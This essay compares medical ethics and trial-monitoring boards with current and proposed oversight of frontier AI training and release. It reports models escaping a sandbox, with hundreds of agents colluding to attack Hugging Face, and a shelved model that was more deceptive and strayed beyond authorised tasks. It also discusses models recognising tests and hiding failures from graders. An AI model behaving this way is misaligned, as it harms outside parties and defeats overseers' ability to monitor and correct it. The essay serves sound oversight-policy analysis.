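Defenders of commercial boards say these boards are faster because they are better organised. They meet at least weekly and pay their members, while university boards rely on professors who have other work. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to approve a study, and two attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Some of the difference may be because university boards often try to improve a study's design as well as check whether it is safe.

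A commercial board also has no stake in a particular professor's career or a university's reputation, so it may refuse a famous surgeon more easily than the surgeon's own colleagues would. But those colleagues may know that the surgeon is careless, which a distant board would not learn from the application.

There is little evidence on which kind of board protects people better. GAO's experts knew of no proof that the recommended safeguards against conflicts of interest lead to more ethical decisions. Boards compete on speed because it is easy to measure, and a sponsor choosing between two boards cannot easily tell which is more careful.

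Researchers could turn GAO's undercover test into a fair comparison. They could write 20 realistic study plans, half with a serious hidden danger, and send each to a random selection of commercial and university boards that had agreed in advance to take part. The commercial boards might miss more of the dangers, or they might be just as careful and several weeks faster.

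## Who can stop the release of a frontier AI model today?

An American AI company can release a new model to millions of people without approval from anyone outside the company, whereas a drug company needs an ethics board's approval before it can give a new pill to its first volunteer. As of December 2026, a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit board comes closest to holding a binding veto. The European Commission can force a model off the European market, but companies do not need its permission beforehand. Several outside groups now test models from inside the companies, but none has announced that it has the power to stop a release.

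### OpenAI's safety committee

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release or require the company to reduce a risk. The committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models, is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This nonprofit controls the for-profit company, appoints its directors and can remove them. When OpenAI took this form in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, several of which protect the committee.

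Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, compared these promises with what OpenAI has disclosed. The committee should have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. If it does, its refusal binds management much as an ethics board's refusal binds a hospital. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could stop a training run as well as a release.

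The committee has used its power to delay releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Similarly, ethics boards seldom refuse a study but often send one back. Nobody knows what would happen if the committee refused a model and the company wanted to release it anyway, though the attorneys general could presumably go to court to enforce their agreements.

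The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit, and in early September 2026 all of those directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. When they decide safety questions as company directors, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. But if they refused a release, they would be overruling a company they help run. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run firms that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website.

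The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit oversees the company full-time. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, but OpenAI has not disclosed how the committee learns about accidents and near misses.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it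 can verify from outside.

Christiano's arrival may also reduce the overlap between the boards. The agreements with the attorneys general required that, by late October 2026, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. His statement mentions only that board, so he would meet this requirement unless he has also joined the company's board.

Most safety decisions start lower down, with a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group. It recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and management decides. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. In it, the company promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. California can penalise the company for breaking the framework, but OpenAI does not need the state's approval to release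 a model.

OpenAI also has an older and stricter document, the Preparedness Framework, which covers models used only internally. Under it, the company should stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous ability until suitable safeguards are in place. The newer document leaves out or weakens such commitments, which, according to Not For Private Gain, casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to them. OpenAI describes the two documents as complementary and plans to keep using both. In August 2026, when a forthcoming model called Astra seemed close to the critical level in hacking, the company paused some of its training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

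A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. The model had been due out in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said that it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. It is unclear whether management or the committee made the final decision. Either way, the decision suggests that internal review can stop a release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

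### The board that Microsoft bypassed

A veto may have little effect if nobody outside the company enforces it, as an earlier committee at OpenAI illustrates. OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard the test used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out.

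Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later. The tests were small, and there is no public evidence that they injured anyone. But a university that starts a study without its ethics board's approval can lose its federal research grants, while Microsoft faced no comparable penalty. The present committee is in a stronger position because two attorneys general have a written statement of its powers.

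### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trustees choose their own successors and can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they cannot veto the release of individual models. If they thought the company was reckless, their main remedy would be to change the board. That power is a strong threat, but using it would be a slow way to stop an imminent release.

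Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a senior colleague responsible for the policy decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They inform or consult the board and the trust on some decisions, but neither body has publicly refused a model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's best-known pauses on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These are substantial delays for a company racing rivals, but Anthropic adopted them voluntarily and could presumably choose to end them.

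### Assessors inside the companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop testing. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

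The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

The attack strengthened the case for outsiders who watch a model while the company is still developing it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. It wants an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

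There had been earlier steps in this direction. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways around the systems that monitor its AI agents. In August METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Because that investigation came after the attack, it could influence only OpenAI's later decisions.

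In September Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements for four pilots:

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
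| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one report, with the full version for the committee |

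Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. They can also study selected internal tests, many records of past training runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

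OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce. It approves Transluce's individual staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The sponsor of a drug trial similarly picks its monitoring board, but usually pays the members too. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee.

Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI may see it early and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its developers, it could not warn the public before the model came out, but it could warn the committee, which will receive the complete report and can halt a release.

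Apollo has similar terms. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits an essential part of the deal.

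The right is valuable because a reader who knows that evidence is missing can discount the conclusion. But a company with something to hide might prefer that reviewers report poor access rather than a dangerous model.

These terms are still better than what outside testers had before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's earlier contracts, which required testers to submit publications for OpenAI's written approval. The contracts treated their own terms as confidential, along with anything testers discovered by using unreleased models.

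### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Critics say the pilots fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

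Such conversations matter because an assessor who relies only on documents may never learn which ones to request. An employee who has seen a safety test go wrong can tell the assessor where to look, but might keep quiet if the company has to take part in the conversation.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

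The critics are right that Altman has not yet kept his promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but notes that the company presented them as meeting a commitment to the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

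The arrangement with Apollo was in trouble within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence a decision still under discussion. Nightingale thought the access was too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

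EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo and OpenAI were still talking in early December, so Apollo may still get more access. But the dispute shows that OpenAI can decide how much an assessor sees after the assessor has announced what it will study.

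None of the four assessors has described any right to halt training or a release. If Apollo found that a new OpenAI model was sabotaging the company's safety tests, it could tell OpenAI and later publish a report, perhaps without the evidence. It could also leave and explain why. A monitoring board that advises stopping a trial has no legal power either, but it has usually seen results that the sponsor has not. Apollo, by contrast, would be arguing with a company that knows more about the model than it does.

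Publicity can still have an effect. A report in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### What governments can do now

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Minimum standards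 for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

An auditor under the Accord may find problems and embarrass a company into delaying a model, but it cannot veto a release, because the Accord's commitments are not binding. The companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors.

European law is stronger. The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with them. Companies that sign the code agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models unless, for instance, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators report their findings but cannot block a release. In its framework, which is partly meant to meet the code, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside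 experts.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act, can require a company to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company that ignores such a demand up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these binding powers in August 2026 and has apparently not yet used them to remove a model. They resemble a regulator's power to recall a drug more than an ethics board's power to refuse a trial, because a company can release its model before the Commission acts. A withdrawal in Europe also need not affect users elsewhere.

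### Who would hold a veto under the American proposals?

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Other terms |
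|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | An advanced model would need approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm that models unintentionally do to others |

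All three would give the government a binding veto. The MONITOR Act comes closest to an ethics board, because a company could not release a model until the regulator approved it. A power to block works more like an FDA clinical hold, which stops a drug trial only if the agency acts. The difference matters most when a regulator has too few staff to review a model in time, because a rule requiring approval would then delay the release, while a power to block would let it go ahead.

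The FRONTIER Act would leave the regulator to judge danger without binding federal standards. That makes the law easier to adapt as models change, but it could lead to inconsistent decisions, as happens when ethics boards decide whether a risk is "reasonable".

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to combine inside access with the power to block a model, since evaluators inside the companies would work for the government, which has that power. The act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months.

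Amodei's November plan would also let the government veto risky training. It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping the rules to its own advantage.

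OpenAI has a more practical objection to government-led review. Faisal reports that the company thinks the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and prefers to invite outside groups such as Apollo. The government may lack both, but it could hire those same groups and legally require companies to give them access. OpenAI's dispute with Apollo weakens its case, because the company is still deciding how much access to give a group it chose itself.

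A veto over training could cover dangers that a veto over releases would not. In the Hugging Face attack, the models did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so whether it covers a model that a company keeps for its own use would depend on how the final law defines a release.

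## Would a medical-style board work for frontier AI?

A board could monitor a frontier model during training much as a data safety monitoring board monitors a clinical trial, and a developer could set one up without waiting for Congress. But its members would have no outcome to track that is as clear as deaths in a trial, and they would usually know less about the model than the company they were advising. In the United States, they also could not yet turn to a regulator like the FDA if the company ignored them.

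### What people have proposed

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) compared three kinds of committee that American research institutions have: ethics boards, committees that protect laboratory animals, and biosafety committees, which review work with altered genes and dangerous germs. Jordan thought biosafety committees might be the best model for AI because they review the research with the most scientific uncertainty.

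Biosafety committees began in the 1970s, after scientists voluntarily paused some gene-splicing experiments. Riskier experiments get more scrutiny. A researcher who makes a low-risk change to a mouse's genes only has to notify the committee when the work starts. A researcher who wants to make a germ resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it must get approval from both the committee and the NIH director. Jordan proposed four similar risk groups for AI. The lowest would include software that adjusts a video game to its player, and a national committee would review the most dangerous projects.

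Stanford University has used a milder form of review, called the Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they set it up because American ethics boards do not consider the long-range effects of applying research. A Stanford institute that funds AI projects withheld grants until applicants had completed the review, which required them to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. For example, a team building an AI to stop students dropping out might realise that the AI could focus on students who were easy to keep and neglect those most at risk.

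The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large proposal and 29% of the small ones. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to repeat it. These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who may want more of the institute's money, and they don't show whether the projects became less harmful. The institute also kept the final decision on each grant. A frontier developer does not need a university's money, so this method would have little influence on it.

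In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) considered boards that AI companies might set up for themselves. Managers can disband a board that is part of the company. A board set up as a separate organisation can bind the company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of breaking that contract is financial. Schuett and colleagues found only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it several years ahead through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's budget.

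Advisory boards have sometimes ended badly. Google closed one a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them.

Less famous companies have boards too. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms, and three of those boards had no power to make decisions. One financial firm measured its board's success by the absence of public failures, which could equally be due to luck.

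The most detailed recent plan is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers seven questions about outside evaluators who work inside a developer: what they examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they alert if they find something serious. It recommends that evaluators stay continuously, have the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from the report, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

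Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first take serious concerns to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If the response was inadequate, the evaluators would go to the company's directors or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They would go to the government last, in particularly serious cases that the company had failed to resolve. Many developers may lack a suitable body for the middle step, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk committees at only three of 12. Charnock and colleagues also leave open which findings should trigger escalation, a question that a stopping boundary helps to answer in a trial.

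None of these proposals takes a monitoring board as its model, and proposals that do seem to be very rare. The closest in substance may be *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows mainly from how the US government certifies aircraft. Under this plan, a regulator would authorise a large training run before it began, based partly on the developer's estimates of how the model's abilities would grow. The regulator would also monitor the training and set the requirements the model must meet before release.

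### Which board would do which job?

Approving a training run in advance is most like an ethics board's work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests working towards such approval in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need permission, as people already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe.

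Such a reviewer would know less about what it was approving than an ethics board does. The heart failure company can state the dose of its pill in the protocol, but a developer cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do after training. Advance approval is therefore better suited to checking the developer's precautions, such as the strength of its sandbox, than to judging the model.

Watching a model's training and the company's own use of it resembles a monitoring board's work. Charnock and colleagues explain why testing the finished model is not enough. A model's tendency to deceive can increase during training and then become hidden because the model has learned to word its reasoning innocuously or no longer writes it out. In one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which its output mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Someone who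 saw only the final version would not know when such a change began or what caused it.

Permission to release a model corresponds to the FDA's decision on whether a company may sell a drug. It would be sensible to have different people approve a training run, monitor it, and decide on release, as medicine does with the equivalent jobs. A committee that had approved a training run might be slow to admit halfway through that it had been wrong.

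### Where the comparison breaks down

A training run lacks the fixed question and control group of a clinical trial, and it produces a model that can do thousands of things. A board can compare the model with a checkpoint, a version saved earlier in training, but the two differ in everything the model has learned since. The board also cannot wait for the worst outcome to happen a few times before it acts, the way the torcetrapib board waited for deaths.

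The board would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often the model lies in tests. These can mislead, as in CAST, where the drugs controlled patients' extra heartbeats but increased deaths. Training a model until it stops lying in tests could similarly teach it to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, Hacker-Opus, that strongly tended to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, yet the model was very willing to take part in a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face.

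Chance would be a smaller problem for an AI board than for a medical one. An AI board can run a test thousands of times on identical copies of a model, while the board of a heart trial may wait months for another 100 deaths. It is much harder to know whether the test measures the right thing.

An AI board depends on the developer for its information, whereas a medical monitoring board sees trial results that the sponsor has not seen. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could withhold information, delay it or hide it in long documents. Even willing companies may not provide everything. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

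A developer has to know that its model is misbehaving to fix it, so copying medicine's data firewall would be a mistake. The board could instead keep its test questions secret. If outside evaluators wrote the questions and the developer never saw them, it could not train the model to pass. The board would then know something the developer did not, which would make its advice harder to dismiss.

Patients in a trial usually agree to the risk and can leave, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. An ethics board's rules would do little for such outsiders, because those rules protect research subjects. Biosafety committees are a better model in this respect, since a germ can infect people outside the laboratory. The FDA requires a monitoring board only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, and the same reasoning would support a compulsory board for AI.

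A drug company listens to its monitoring board partly because the FDA can halt a trial, and it knows that its rivals must satisfy the same agency. An AI developer that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful company that releases a similar model a month later, leaving the public no safer. This is the best argument for applying the same rule to every developer, and a weakness of any board that only the most careful companies accept.

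An AI company choosing a board would also struggle to find suitable members, much as the sponsor of a rare-disease trial does. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that real enforcement is lacking if the only experts who can audit AI systems work for the companies. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer, because the pool of experts is so small. They prefer disclosure and a ban on significant commercial ties, and also discuss cooling-off periods. Some senior American bank examiners, for instance, may not take paid work from a bank they supervised for a year after leaving their agency.

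Finally, an AI board would have to move faster than one that meets once or twice a year. OpenAI resumed its tests three days after its agents crashed an internal server, so evaluators would have to be on site between meetings. The US government already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

### The case against copying the FDA

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines "approval regulation", in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would because they need approval, and drug companies also want a good reputation with the regulator because most of their future profit depends on new drugs.

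The system works for drugs because a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. An AI model can change after testing, because customers can fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) or connect it to new tools, and either can make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide how much change makes a new model, and whether to approve the developer's work, the customer's changes or both.

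Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely and how severe it is. For AI, people can list some possible disasters but can't estimate their probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare the tests for dangerous AI behaviour to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

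Unlike a drug that is abandoned after failing trials, an AI model can be dangerous without being released, because thieves might steal it or, as *Certified Safe* warns, the company might use it internally without permission. Enforcement could also be difficult. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their tests. Companies made 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

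Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Laboratories might move to countries with weaker rules, but in drug regulation Europe moved towards stricter American standards. The FDA began with the power to remove products from sale under a 1906 law, and only later gained the power to review drugs in advance. They suggest that lighter rules for AI could similarly help regulators learn what to require.

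When regulators learn gradually, people can suffer terrible harm before the rules improve. In 1938, the FDA gained the power to review drugs before they were sold, after an untested liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most catastrophic risks from AI may call for stricter rules from the start, because there might be no way to recover from the first disaster.

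Their objections are strongest against a licence that certifies a model as safe, since nobody can yet measure a model's total risk. They apply less to a board that watches for a few specific warning signs, such as a model escaping from its sandbox, because the board can recognise an escape without knowing the probability of every disaster. Evaluators working inside the company would also partly address the worry about hidden tests.

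### Would an AI board be too cautious?

Ethics boards tend to err towards caution, and an AI board might do so for the same reason. People would blame it for a disaster caused by a model it had approved, but not for the deaths of patients whom a delayed model might have helped.

However, an AI board might face less pressure to be overcautious than a medical ethics board does. Future patients rarely complain to an ethics board, but a developer losing its lead would complain loudly. Ethics boards also spend much of their effort on the consent forms of fairly harmless studies, while an AI board could review only a few very large training runs. If the developer chose and paid the board's members, they might well be too lenient.

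The usual reply to the charge of being too cautious is that a catastrophe would be far worse than a delay. Suppose a new model would save 12,000 lives a year, so a month's pause would mean 1,000 more deaths. If the danger is a disaster that would kill 100 million people, the pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one in 100,000.

This argument can justify almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh the delay, and nobody can measure a change in risk of one in 100,000. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrific imagined result should not automatically lead to the most restrictive rule. A pause also reduces the risk only if someone uses the time to find and fix a fault. So the argument supports pausing a run only when there is a specific warning sign and the board explains what it hopes to learn before training resumes.

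### A charter for one training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a new model for 100 days. This charter would fit on a page:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | The board watches this run and the company's own use of the model. It does not judge whether the model is useful or profitable. |
| Members | Five people, including a safety researcher, a security engineer and a statistician. None may have financial ties to the developer or a rival during the run or for a year afterwards. Three make a quorum, and any two can call a meeting. |
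| Access | Evaluators on site see checkpoints, training records, incident reports and staff messages about the run, and may talk to staff in private. The company must explain any refusal in writing within two days. |
| Looks | The board reviews the evidence every ten days, and within 24 hours of any trigger. |
| Emergency triggers | The model leaves its sandbox, enters a system without permission or evades monitoring; or the company fails to supply the data for a scheduled look. |
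| Test trigger | The model exceeds a limit, set before training, for a dangerous ability or for deception, and a repeat test confirms it. |
| Default action | Any trigger pauses training and internal use. After an emergency trigger, the pause lasts until a majority votes to resume. After a test trigger, it ends after 14 days unless a majority votes to extend it. |
| Appeal | The company can appeal to three outside experts whom it did not choose. They decide within ten days, and the pause continues meanwhile. |
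| Reports | The board publishes its findings every three months. If the company restarts without permission, the board tells the government at once. |

Several of these rules address weaknesses in earlier proposals. Schuett and colleagues point out that a high quorum can leave a board unable to act, and that a board which meets only at the company's request cannot deal with an emergency. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may depend on the developer to tell them about a trigger, so this charter gives them direct access to the incident reports. A developer could also adopt the suggestion in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that technical staff as well as managers should be able to start an emergency pause.

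The default action is what happens if the members disagree or cannot meet in time. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, so a slow review favoured the company. A study cannot begin without an ethics board's approval, so a slow review there delays the research. The charter uses both defaults. An escaped model stays off until the board is satisfied, but a worrying test score cannot hold up the run indefinitely just because members are unavailable.

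Suppose that before training, everyone agrees on a limit for deception. The model may hide failed steps from its grader in no more than 5% of tasks. At the fourth review it does so in 9%, and a repeat test gives 8%, so training pauses. The evaluators compare checkpoints and find that the behaviour began soon after the company added a new set of programming tasks, some of which rewarded the model for covering up its mistakes. The company removes those tasks and returns to the checkpoint from before they were added. The rate falls to 2%, and the board votes four to one to resume training.

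A medical board can stop a drug, but it cannot return the patients to the state they were in a month earlier. An AI developer that has saved its checkpoints can restore an earlier version of a model, so a pause in training may set the developer back less than it seems, provided nobody has yet used the model for important work. Still, a low score on a test for failures might mean only that the model has become better at hiding them, so the evaluators would need to try other tests before trusting the result.

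### Twenty tests and a false alarm

The charter requires a repeat test because checking many behaviours produces false alarms, just as checking many side effects does in a drug trial. Suppose the evaluators run 20 independent tests at each look, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm at a single look is then 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Over ten looks, the board should expect about ten false alarms, an average of one per look. If each paused training for a week, a 100-day run would take 170 days.

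The board could demand stronger evidence from every test. To cut the chance of any false alarm at one look to 5%, it would have to lower each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.25%. But a test that used to catch a real problem 80% of the time would then catch it only about 37% of the time.

Repeating the suspicious tests works better. Suppose the evaluators rerun any test that raises an alarm, using four times as many questions, all of them new. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, the same as with the stricter threshold. A real problem would almost always show up in the larger test, so the board would still catch it about 80% of the time. The board should then expect one confirmed false alarm in every two training runs. A drug trial can rarely repeat a test this way, because it would need thousands of new patients.

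The 64% is probably too high for real tests, since results from tests of related behaviours tend to be correlated. Repeating a test protects only against chance errors. A badly designed test that scores a joke as a threat will do so again when repeated. A model that can detect when it is being tested may pass all 20 tests, so evaluators would have no failed test to repeat.

The emergency triggers don't require a significance test. If the records show that a model has broken into another company's computers, the evaluators only have to check that they have read the records correctly.

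### What could start now, and what needs a law

A developer could adopt nearly all of this charter by contract. It could give evaluators the access that its own safety staff have, agree on triggers before training and promise to pause when one occurs. It could pay the board through a trust, several years in advance, as Meta does. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive has already committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously. They also suggest that developers promise by contract not to sue evaluators for good-faith work, which would make it easier for evaluators to report bad news.

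A contract is a limited check because the company can let it expire, or break it and pay the penalty if a delay would cost more. A company that expects bad findings can also decline to sign. Charnock and colleagues mention a clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them keep the worst reports from being published.

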